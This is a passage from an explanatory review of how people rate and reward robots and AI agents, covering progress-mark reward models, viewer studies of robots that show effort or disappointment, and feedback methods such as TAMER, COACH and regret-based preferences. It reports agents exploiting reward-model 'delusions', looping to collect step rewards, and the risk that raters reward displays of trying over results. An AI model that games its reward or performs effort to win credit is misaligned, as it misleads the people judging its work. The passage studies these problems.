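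People agreed well about which moments in a recording were better, but not about how high to draw the curve. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the order of moments within the same recording. It also learned to score successful moments at least 0.9 and all others at most 0.7, which kept a gap between successes and even the most promising near misses.

Even when finishing a task scores higher than almost finishing it, an agent can have a reason to stop short, because it collects the score at every step. Suppose an arm holds a green block just above a red one with 100 steps left, and this position earns 0.7 points per step. Waiting earns 70 points. Placing the block successfully earns 90, but dropping it leaves the arm with, say, 0.3 per step, or 30 points. If we ignore discounting, the arm should try only if its chance of success is more than two thirds.

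The agents in the study did learn to complete their tasks. In the easiest test conditions, they lifted a green object in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%, with ten starting positions per task. With objects they had never seen, the rates were 50% and 40%. A person watching the robot judged whether each trial succeeded.

Early agents also exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", high scores from the reward model for behaviour nobody wanted. Raters then sketched curves for those recordings, and two or three rounds usually fixed the problem. Cabi and colleagues warn that sketching doesn't suit every task. Walking, for instance, repeats the same cycle, so progress is hard to draw.

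### Marking progress in the playroom

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) describes agents in a simulated house full of toys, where a person types an instruction such as "take the white robot and place it on the bed". The group trained the agents to imitate people and used raters only to evaluate them. Raters marked each episode as a success or a failure, with no marks for progress, and recorded when each success first occurred.

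By this standard, the best agent succeeded in 59% of live interactions with people. The group noted that when the agent failed, it often did something "close" to what the person had asked. The raters evidently could recognize these near misses and withhold credit, at least when they were judging only success or failure. They didn't always agree, though. When several people rated the same episode of a human player following an instruction, about 88% of individual ratings matched the majority.

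The group also explained why it did not train on such ratings from the start. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 of them before seeing a success to reward. Raters can avoid this wait by rewarding progress, once the agent has learned to make some through imitation.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) had raters watch recordings of an agent and mark moments when it made progress or went wrong. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", raters could give a positive mark each time the agent completed a step: picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf. Picking up the wrong object or wandering into another room deserved a negative mark. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on about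 365,000 episodes.

The marks trained a model of utility, U, which estimates how well an episode has gone so far. If a positive mark lies between two moments, the later one should have the higher utility, and if a negative mark does, the earlier one should. Between moments with no marks, training pushed the utility to stay the same. The agent's reward at each step was the change:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

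where x<sub>t</sub> is everything the agent has seen and heard up to that time. This is close to the potential-based form with γ = 1. An agent that picks up the duck and then stands still gets the reward for picking it up only once. If it drops the duck and picks it up again, it should lose roughly what it gains. The match isn't exact, because the agent discounted later rewards and the utility depended on the whole history. There was also no separate reward for success that the theorem could protect.

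Visible progress still earned much of the reward. If each of the three positive marks for the duck raises the utility equally, an agent that carries the duck into the bedroom but never shelves it gets two thirds of the reward. That would matter little for an agent that can finish the task, since finishing earns the remaining third.

To keep the model from rewarding purposeful behaviour regardless of the instruction, the team replaced the person's instruction in some training examples with one from another episode and labelled the agent's behaviour as wrong. An agent that walks straight to a duck and picks it up looks just as purposeful if the instruction was to find a ball, so the model had to learn to judge whether the action fitted the request.

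People judged the new agent successful in 89% of live interactions, which is 93% of the human rate. Visible effort might have influenced their judgments, so tests scored by a program are better evidence about achieved outcomes. In one test, a program checked whether the agent had put one named object next to another. The agent trained on progress marks succeeded about twice as often as the one trained only by imitation, so rewarding visible progress did help it get more done.

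The team worried mainly that the agent would be short-sighted. If raters usually mark an action as a mistake, an agent may avoid it even when the task requires it. For example, it might have to take something off a crowded shelf before the duck will fit.

### Progress labels for robots

Progress labels have since become common in robotics, partly because a robot that learns only from final success gets little guidance in a long task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes labels that come from people, AI models and elapsed time. Labels based on elapsed time are the easiest to produce. An engineer labels each frame in a recording of a successful attempt by how much of the time has passed, so the halfway frame counts as 50% progress.

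Labelling frames by elapsed time goes wrong when a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes the task. The frame with the cup on the floor gets a higher label than the earlier frame with the cup in the gripper. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests using only smooth, successful recordings can't show whether a model has learned to recognise progress or only elapsed time.

Several recent projects therefore label setbacks explicitly. In *HELP* (2026), people inspect videos from several angles and mark moments such as failed grasps and drops, with negative values where progress reverses. *Event2Reward* (2026) labels stalls, setbacks and recoveries. Human annotators and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 8,146 recordings and agreed on the main category for about 88% of them.

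Asking for simpler judgements also seems to help. In *Grana* (2026), 12 annotators worked on 100 recordings. Scoring progress directly took them 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76% of the results were acceptable under the study's rules. Marking subtasks and action quality instead took 1.5 minutes, and 90% were acceptable. *ARM* (2026) simplifies the judgement further, to a choice of three labels: +1 for progress, 0 for standing still or waiting, and −1 for moving away from the goal, making an error or failing.

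*ARM*'s rule gives a robot that reaches for a cup and knocks it over a lower label than one that does nothing, even if its intent was clear. This is the opposite of rewarding apparent intent, and it could make a robot too cautious. Suppose a grasp works 40% of the time, and the reward is +1 if it works and −1 if it fails. Trying earns −0.2 on average and waiting earns 0, so the robot should wait, like the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge. A separate reward for finishing can change that. *RARM* (2026) trains robots on both predicted progress and a signal for task success. If success earned another 5 points in this example, trying would earn 1.8 on average.

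## Robots and game characters rated by how they move

*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) used clips of an animated robot that tries to open a door and fails. In one version the robot then slumps and rolls slowly away, and in another it shows no reaction. Viewers can see that the door stays shut in both, so any difference in their ratings has to come from how the robot behaved. The robot hand and the short Atari clips did not allow this comparison.

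### Disappointment after a failure

Dooley, a character animator at Pixar, animated a model of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot had four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, showing a person into a room, and asking someone to plug it into a power outlet. The team recruited 273 viewers online, and each watched eight clips. The first four clips stopped before the robot acted, and the other four showed it succeeding at two tasks and failing at two.

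Some viewers saw a robot that showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before reaching out. Others saw it go straight to the task. Separately, some viewers saw the robot react to the outcome, rising slightly and rolling off at a lively pace after a success or slumping away after a failure. The rest saw no reaction. After every clip, viewers rated the robot from 1 to 7 on qualities such as appeal, competence and intelligence.

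The team averaged the ratings for competence and intelligence because the two were so closely related. Seeming to care about the outcome raised this average about as much as succeeding did. The average was 4.74 after a success and 3.86 after a failure, a difference of 0.88 points. It was 4.72 when the robot reacted to the outcome and 3.86 when it did not, a difference of 0.86.

Takayama and colleagues don't give separate averages for the four combinations of outcome and reaction, but we can work out one useful comparison. Write S for the average rating after a success and F for the average after a failure, with a small r if the robot reacted and a small n if it did not. If the groups were about equal in size, as the published averages imply, then

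$$\frac{(S_r + F_r) - (S_n + F_n)}{2} = 0.86 \qquad \frac{(S_r + S_n) - (F_r + F_n)}{2} = 0.88$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives F<sub>r</sub> − S<sub>n</sub> = −0.02. So a robot that failed and looked disappointed got the same rating, give or take a few tenths of a point, as one that succeeded and showed no reaction.

We can't tell from this how much the disappointment helped, because we don't know the rating of a robot that failed and showed no reaction. But if viewers gave an unreactive robot any credit for succeeding, disappointment must have helped a failing robot by about the same amount. It would be strange if they gave no credit, so Takayama and colleagues are probably right that a reaction can make a robot seem more capable even when it fails.

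The mistaken-result account doesn't explain well why the overall average rating rose. A reaction might help viewers notice how the task ended, but that should raise the ratings of successes and lower those of failures, leaving the average about the same.

The other two accounts are harder to tell apart. Viewers may have credited the robot for wanting to succeed, or for apparently noticing its failure when it slumped. Noticing failure is a real ability, since the robot could then try again or fetch help. In these clips, however, Dooley noticed the failure, not the robot. A trained agent could likewise learn to slump without detecting anything.

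These ratings are very different from a training reward. Viewers judged how competent the robot seemed. If they had been asked which clip came closer to an open door, they might have chosen the one where the door opened nearly every time. If raters did value the display as much as the result, an agent would get as much reward for failing and slumping as for succeeding without a reaction, and slumping is much easier to learn than opening doors.

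The experiment has other limits. Viewers watched animations that ignored some of the PR2's physical constraints, and they could replay them. The reaction combined changes in height, position and pace, so we can't tell which of these mattered, or whether any extra movement would have had the same effect. A robot that spun round once after every task, whatever the outcome, would have been a useful control.

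### Making the goal clear before acting

Viewers rated forethought on clips that stopped before the robot acted, so they couldn't see the result. They were more sure of what the robot was trying to do when it showed forethought (5.69 versus 5.20 on the seven-point scale). But forethought made no significant difference to the number of correct descriptions, which the team defined as those containing one of two keywords for the task.

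The keyword count was a crude measure of accuracy. For the robot showing a person into a room, the keywords were "direct" and "greet", and only 29% of descriptions contained either, compared with 84% for the door. A viewer who wrote that the robot was showing someone the way would have been counted as wrong despite understanding it. Forethought may therefore have improved accuracy without the team detecting it. If it didn't, raters who rely on it are a worry, because it makes them more confident but no more accurate.

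Forethought also raised the robot's appeal from 4.27 to 4.83 and its approachability from 4.54 to 5.05, which fits the finding that people like to watch shapes with a goal. It had no significant effect on ratings of competence, so viewers apparently did not treat visible purpose as evidence of skill.

Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2019), in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that techniques from film animation generally improve how people see robots and help them understand what a robot means to do. The studies were mostly small. The median live study had 23 participants, and 273 of the 402 people in the video studies were Takayama and colleagues' viewers.

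The review also covers work by Anca Dragan and colleagues on the difference between predictable and legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for either of two cups. A direct reach has a probability of 0.4 if the goal is the left cup and 0.3 if it is the right one, while a reach that swings wide to the left has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02. If both cups are equally likely at first, the direct reach makes an observer 57% sure of the left cup, and the wide one makes them 91% sure. The wide reach is less expected and takes longer, but it makes the goal clearer.

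Raters who reward clear purpose could therefore train a robot arm to take a longer path. That may be worthwhile when the robot works beside a person, because people work better with a robot when they can tell early what it is about to do.

### Trying to lift a cup that is too heavy

Some researchers have built robots that deliberately show what they are failing to do. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, used a simulated PR2 with five impossible tasks, such as lifting a cup that was too heavy and opening a locked cabinet. The robot's hand gets as far as it can and then stays there, while its elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the hand would have made. To find this motion, a computer minimises

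$$\sum_b d\big(\Delta_b,\; x_d - x_f\big)$$

plus a penalty for jerky movement. Here x<sub>f</sub> is where the hand got stuck and x<sub>d</sub> is where it should have ended up, so their difference is the missing movement. Δ<sub>b</sub> is how far body part b moves, and d measures how badly the two movements match. For the heavy cup, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow. It does this three times, quickly on the way up and more slowly on the way down.

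The robot's movements depended on the choice of d. One version made it barely move when it was supposed to push a shelf, and another made it twist its elbow exaggeratedly when lifting the cup. The final version favoured large movements but put more weight on their direction.

In the main study, 120 people saw either this expressive motion or a robot that moved back and forth to the point where it got stuck. Of those who saw the expressive motion, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the plain motion. They were also better at working out why the robot couldn't do the task. When all the participants then saw both versions and compared them, they found the expressive robot more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it.

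Neither robot moved the cup, and viewers had just answered questions about why the robot couldn't, so they can hardly have mistaken the attempt for a success. This looks like good evidence for the intention account, but a robot that makes the problem clear is also more useful, because a colleague who sees that the cup is too heavy can take something out of it. Kwon and colleagues didn't ask which robot had done more of the task.

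Their method is honest because it is meant to keep people from overestimating the robot. It also shows what training might produce if raters rewarded visible effort. The computer searches for the motion that most resembles success while the hand makes no progress, and rewarding an agent for seeming to try would encourage the same motion.

Viewers sometimes see effort in robot movements designed only to be functional. *ELEGNT* (2025) compared expressive and purely functional movements in a robot shaped like a lamp. In a task where the robot had to report a failure, one participant said that the expressive version had "a resilient spirit". But the functional version also stretched towards a note before displaying its failure message, and another participant said that it "seemed to struggle". According to *ExpressMM* (2026), the expressive movements improved people's engagement and their opinion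 of the robot, especially in social tasks. *ExpressMM* also describes systems that use language models to turn written instructions into expressive behaviour without a professional animator.

### Betting on a robot that has failed

People may be less generous when a wrong judgement costs them money. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, told 326 online viewers that a robot arm had to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before and after watching a video, viewers bet two dollars on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scored this confidence as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

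| What the robot did | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached towards the bottle and froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | | +1.31 |

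Viewers lost the most confidence in the robot that pushed the bottle, even though it was visibly attempting the right task. They lost little confidence in the robot that threw away a stapler, which did the wrong task smoothly. One viewer wrote of the stapler robot, "I believe in its abilities", but doubted that it would choose the right object next time. These viewers seem to have given more credit for skilful movement than for pursuing the right goal. However, the evidence that the five failures differed is fairly weak, because the result fell just short of the team's threshold after a correction for multiple tests.

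After watching the robot throw the thermos away, 42% of viewers said that the robot had successfully moved the water bottle, although the bottle was still on the table. They had a clear view, but the thermos looked enough like a bottle, and the movement enough like the task, for them to believe the robot had succeeded.

Success mattered more than any of this. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the type of failure made no detectable difference. After two more successful videos, 95% of all viewers bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. But the bets measured what viewers expected, and a viewer could admire an attempt and still expect the next one to fail. The closed gripper also made the robot look clumsy, so the low score doesn't show that viewers gave no credit for effort.

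### Preferring a robot without trusting it

Studies with live robots also suggest that the answer depends on what raters are asked. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks. Average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the robot succeeded and showed a happy face, 57.0 after it failed, and 65.6 after it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered fully, but ratings of its competence only partly. The study had no comparison group without the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

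Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, compared two apologies. A service robot brought sweets to 40 people but stopped too far away to hand them over. It then apologised, either in fixed words or in words that an AI model had adapted to the person's expression. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology, and some called it "sincere". But trust fell after the failure with both apologies, with no clear difference between them. A reward model trained on the first answer would learn to apologise well, while one trained on the second would have to learn to deliver the sweets. (The apology was spoken, so the study says little about movement.)

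A third experiment found that behaviour could also protect trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* by Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes that helped them decode a message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which was either good or bad at finding useful cubes. It also either ignored the student or followed them around, dancing when they found a useful cube and lowering its head when they didn't.

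Students trusted the attentive but incompetent dog about as much as the competent ones, and much more than the dog that was neither competent nor attentive. When they then solved puzzles with its advice, they followed its wrong answers about as often as a competent dog's. One student said, "It was trying its best." Yet students who had worked with an incompetent dog had evidently noticed its poor performance, since they rated its competence at 5.5 out of 9, compared with 7.03 for a competent one.

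This is the strongest sign in these studies that people may forgive poor results in a machine that seems to mean well. But the dog mostly showed interest in the student, not in finding cubes, so the students may have been rewarding its company more than its effort. Each group also had only about 20 students, and the puzzle result was borderline. Manor and colleagues found no difference between the attentive incompetent dog and the competent ones, but they could easily have missed one with groups that small.

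### Passing for human in a video game

In a game, researchers can change only the style of movement and keep the result roughly constant. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Navigates Like Me* with three agents that had to run to a target in a 3D video game. After training, all three reached the target reliably, in about 12 seconds on average.

Two of the agents came from earlier work. They were rewarded for reaching the target quickly without dying, and they tended to swing the camera around, run into walls and sometimes move oddly slowly. A new third agent was also penalized for these habits and had finer control over its turns. Judges watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and chose which moved more like a human would in the real world. The median judge picked the person in 83% of pairs with either of the older agents, but in only 50% with the new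 one, no better than guessing.

The team also analysed the reasons judges gave for 395 of these choices. Judges most often mentioned smooth movement, responses to the surroundings and goal-directedness, and some mentioned avoiding collisions. Smoothness, or the lack of it, made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a player humanlike and about 49% of the reasons for calling one unlike a human. Judges also described some players as lacking direction, although every agent had learned to reach the target.

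The same movement could be taken as a sign of a human or a machine. One judge attributed a bump into a wall to a human player who had briefly looked away from the screen. Judges who were often wrong tended to associate smooth movement with machines, presumably because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Experience with video games didn't make judges more accurate.

Milani and colleagues asked raters who seemed human, so these choices don't measure performance. They do show how easily training can change the impression an agent makes while its results stay much the same. A few small penalties and finer control over turns were enough, and a reward model could learn similar penalties from raters who prefer smooth clips. The smoother agent was barely faster in this game, but preferring smooth movement would make sense for a robot carrying hot soup, since a jerky robot is more likely to spill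 it.

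## Trainers who reward the decision rather than the result

A rater who marks down a robot for moving jerkily, before it has spilled any soup, is judging the robot's actions rather than their result. People who train agents by giving rewards while the agent works often judge the same way, and some reward an action before the agent has taken it.

### Rewards for actions not yet taken

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people play a game teaching a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could only send rewards or punishments, by dragging the mouse up or down on a scale from −1 to 1. If they clicked on an object while dragging, the message was about that object. The instructions described all of these messages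 as feedback.

Many players used rewards attached to objects to tell Sophie what to do next. The clearest cases are rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it, because leaving it there is not a step in baking a cake. Thomaz (2006) reports in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, her thesis on the same experiment, that 15 of the 18 players gave such rewards. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used. These figures count players, so they don't show what share of the rewards was meant to guide Sophie's next action.

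Sophie's learning program treated every reward as feedback on the action just finished. Suppose Sophie put the bowl back on the shelf, and a player then rewarded the bowl to mean "pick it up again". The program moved its estimate of an action's value 30% of the way towards each new piece of evidence, so a full reward would raise the value of putting the bowl *back* by about 0.3. Players seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects as training went on, and several said in interviews that these rewards "did not seem to be working".

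These players may not have been rewarding an intention. Sophie gave no sign of what it would do next, so players who rewarded the bowl were probably asking Sophie to take it, not praising it for planning to. In a later version of the game, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before choosing one. Thomaz found that players then gave less guidance when Sophie had few options and more when it had many. Evidently, they used the robot's hesitation to judge when it needed help.

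On average, 69.8% of the players' rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie did little right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, which would be a reward for trying. They also suggest that players may have given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

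### A robot that announced its next move

In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) proposed that people infer a robot's intentions and respond to them. They asked readers to imagine a child walking towards a dangerous street, or a dog inching towards a steak within its reach. Most of us would shout, although neither has done anything wrong yet.

When we shout at a dog that is about to take a steak, we may be objecting to its intention, or we may just be trying to stop it. Scolding a dog whose lead is too short for it to reach the steak would be better evidence that the intention itself matters, because there would be no result to prevent.

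Knox and colleagues built the idea into Nexi, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body. While it carried out one movement, Nexi spoke the name of the next one, such as "left". The trainer had two buttons for praising or criticising the current movement and two for the announced one. The learning program linked each press on the second pair to the planned action and to the position in which the robot expected to take it. A robot trained this way can learn to avoid an accident without having one because, in the paper's words, "Intending the event is sufficient."

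This was a prototype, and the comparison between training with and without the extra buttons had not yet been made. Raters watching a clip usually have to infer intent from movement alone, but Nexi announced the action it had actually selected, so its apparent intent and its plan were the same.

### TAMER and the trainer's full verdict

Nexi's learning program was a version of TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, because an action's benefits may come only later. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already taken those later benefits into account. A person who presses the "good" button after a left turn has presumably considered where the turn leads, so the press reflects the turn's full value. The program learns to predict these judgments and picks the action it predicts the trainer will like best,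 without considering any later reward. It allows for the trainer's reaction time by spreading the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach the robot Nexi five behaviours, such as going up to an object and stopping in front of it, or turning away from it. Knox was the only trainer, and only the button presses and the movements of the object differed between behaviours. Teaching Nexi to go to the object took about 27 minutes of active training.

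Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer was wrong about what the robot was doing or sensing. Nexi took a moment to start moving after selecting a new action, so some presses were applied to the wrong action. More often, the object had left the range of the tracking cameras. The robot kept responding to the object's last known position, while the trainer judged the robot by the object's actual position. The team added an alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object.

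That second failure is the opposite of the robot hand case, where the rater couldn't see what had happened. Here the trainer could see everything, including what the robot couldn't. The robot's turn was reasonable given what it had sensed, but it looked like a blunder to someone who didn't know what the robot had sensed. To judge an agent's decisions, a rater has to know what the agent knew when it made them.

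### Praise as a message

Parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet may want the child to conclude that this is the right place to go, or that this is a good way to get candy. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to separate two theories of feedback. Feedback could be reinforcement, a reward that the learner should try to collect, or communication, a message about which action is correct.

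A learner that treats feedback as a message can use the same kind of Bayesian reasoning that observers use to infer goals from a path. It asks which behaviour the teacher would have to want for this feedback to make sense:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here π* is a behaviour the teacher may want, and f<sub>i</sub> is the feedback after action a<sub>i</sub> in state s<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a dog at a fork starts out thinking its owner is equally likely to want it to go left or right. The owner praises a correct turn 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. After one praised left turn, the chance that left is correct is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After two, it is 95%. The dog learns little from further praise, whereas a dog that collects treats would value the tenth as much as the first.

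The theories make different predictions when a task has several steps. Ho and colleagues describe an owner who wants a dog, Fido, to follow a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Fido learns the path if it treats the biscuits as messages, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it walks back and forth along the path and never goes in, like the bicycle that went round in circles. An owner who thought of biscuits as rewards for Fido to maximize would notice this and stop giving them for the intermediate steps, or punish steps back heavily enough to cancel the gain.

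Ho and colleagues tested this in three sets of experiments. People gave feedback on single actions by virtual dogs, then taught a dog programmed to improve over time, and finally taught real learning programs, some of which treated feedback as reward and some as messages. In all three, people were strongly biased towards using feedback as messages. *Punishment* reports that people similarly expected a punishment that conveyed the message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that left the offender worse off.

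People who reward steps towards a goal, like the contractors who rewarded hits in Pong, may therefore be indicating that a step is right, not that they value it for its own sake. The loops appear when a program treats this feedback as something to accumulate.

### The same step, praised and punished

A message about what to do next also depends on who receives it. A piano teacher may praise a beginner but frown at an advanced student for playing a passage the same way.

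In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two runs, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a detour that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and some took the best route. In the third and last run, all the dogs took the detour.

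The table shows how the trainers responded to the first step of the last run. At that point every dog had made the same move and none had reached the goal. The last column shows what the trainers would have done if they had compared the step only with the dog's usual performance.

| Earlier runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Expected from comparison with usual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
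| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

The same step earned praise from trainers who had seen the dog do worse before and criticism from the others. The step's result was the same for all three groups, so it can't explain the difference. However, the trainers didn't judge by improvement alone. A dog that repeated its usual detour had neither improved nor got worse, yet it received clearly negative feedback, and its score did not differ reliably from that of the dog that had got worse. Perhaps trainers compare a step with both the learner's record and the best route, or perhaps they lose patience.

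### The advantage function and COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues describe feedback of this kind with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π. V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the expected total reward if the agent follows π from state s onward.

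An argument in an earlier version of the paper by MacGlashan and colleagues shows how a middling action can deserve praise at first and blame later. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8 points, and the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 2, so the middling action has an advantage of +3. When it nearly always takes the best action, V is about 8, and the middling action has an advantage of −3. The best action's advantage starts at +6 and shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. A trainer who follows this pattern can stop giving praise once the agent has learned. This may be why people taper off their feedback, though they may also just be tired.

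The team's training method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback f directly as an estimate of the advantage. After each action, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)} \, f$$

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>π(s, a) points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Praise therefore makes the action more likely in that state, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting feedback more often. COACH never adds up feedback over time, so a dog trained this way gains nothing by walking back and forth for biscuits. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method settles on a policy that no small change can improve.

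Real trainers cannot look up the agent's policy, so they have to estimate it by watching. Even when they have seen the agent's record, their feedback does not exactly match an advantage, as the steady dog in the experiment shows.

### Judging a delivery van

Live trainers judge one action at a time. Raters who compare clips might also judge decisions, and Knox and colleagues investigated this in a 2022 study of a delivery game. A van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the trip. It loses 1 point for each square of ordinary road and 2 for each square of brick. Some squares have a coin, which adds 1 point each time the van passes, and others have a roadblock, which takes away 1 more.

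Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing clips. After the team removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

The usual formula scores a clip by its summed reward, Σ<sub>t</sub> r<sub>t</sub>. The alternative scores it by regret, which is how much the choices in the clip cost compared with perfect play:

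$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

V*(s) is the most the van can still expect to earn from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it first takes action a. Each term is zero for a best action and positive for any other. When chance plays no part, most of the terms cancel and leave

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

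Suppose the van is on an ordinary road, four squares west of its destination, and there are coins on the two squares to its west. In clip A it drives two squares east and loses 2 points. In clip B it drives two squares west, and the coins offset the 2 points it loses. The totals are −2 for clip A and 0 for clip B, so the usual formula predicts that a rater picks clip B 88% of the time.

From the start, the van can earn at most 47 points, by losing a point on each of three squares and collecting 50. Clip A loses 2 points and leaves 49 still to earn, which also makes 47, so its regret is zero. Clip B leaves 46, because the van has to drive back, so its regret is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, the rater picks clip A 73% of the time.

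Knox and colleagues scored each formula by its average loss in predicting people's real choices. The loss is lower when a formula gives a higher probability to what people chose, and guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Summed reward had a loss of 0.62, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 54% for a person's actual choice. Regret had a loss of 0.57, which corresponds to about 57%. Regret is clearly the better predictor, but both formulas leave much of what people chose unexplained.

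Among pairs whose sums differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. When the team trained policies on the preferences, the regret formula more often produced near-perfect driving from small sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons. With about 180 or more, both formulas always produced it.

These results rule out a rater who only adds up what happens in the clip. They don't show that people judge decisions instead of results, because nothing in the delivery game depends on luck, so judging the decision and judging the result lead to the same rating. The MacGlashan experiment doesn't separate the two cleanly either, since the dog's step was both a mediocre choice and the start of a mediocre trip.

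### What a result cannot tell the developer

A judgement of a decision can contain information that a judgement of a result lacks, so raters who reward the decision are not necessarily biased.

Knox and colleagues prove this with a gamble. An agent can play safe for 0 points or take a risk with an even chance of winning some points or losing 10. If the prize is 11 points, the gamble gains half a point on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble loses half a point on average, so the agent should play safe. Raters who always pick the better result rank a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss in both cases, so a developer can't tell from their rankings which policy is right, however many they provide. Raters who judge the decision rank the gamble above playing safe when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

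The proof assumes perfectly consistent raters. Real raters are less consistent when two clips are close, so the developer can get some idea of the prize's size from how often they disagree. The developer could also ask people to compare whole sets of outcomes. Still, only the first kind of rater needs these aids.

Another problem arises when an agent can end a task early. Adding the same number of points to every step doesn't change the difference in summed reward between two clips of equal length, so comparing those sums can't reveal the added points. But if the delivery van loses 1 point per step, it should hurry, and if it gains 1 point per step, it should keep driving forever. Raters who judge by regret would reveal the difference, because the correct moves differ between the two cases.

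Judging the decision also gives faster feedback. A trainer who criticises a van for turning towards a sheep identifies the bad move immediately, whereas one who penalises the collision leaves the learning program to work out which earlier move caused it. If the van swerves away at the last moment, the criticism is still informative, but a trainer who waits for the result has no collision to penalise.

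So a rater is not making a mistake by preferring an agent that chose well but was unlucky, or by praising a half-finished job done properly. To an observer, though, this rater looks much like one who rewards the agent for trying.

### A good decision is not a good intention

Regret depends on the task and the action, not on the agent's goal. The CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right made excellent decisions on every level where the coin was at the right-hand end, so a rater who judged by regret would have given it the highest rating. By contrast, the short-sighted agent that wasted its key on the way to a gem had the right goal but chose badly.

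The two judgements can conflict in the delivery game. Suppose a van can take a direct road over three brick squares, losing 6 points, or a detour over five ordinary squares, losing 5. The detour is the better decision. To a rater who doesn't know that brick carries a larger penalty, a van on the direct road looks determined, while one on the detour seems to be wandering or heading somewhere else. That rater prefers the direct van and may believe they are judging its choices. A rating shows that decisions count for more than apparent purpose only if the rater knows the penalties and prefers the detour.

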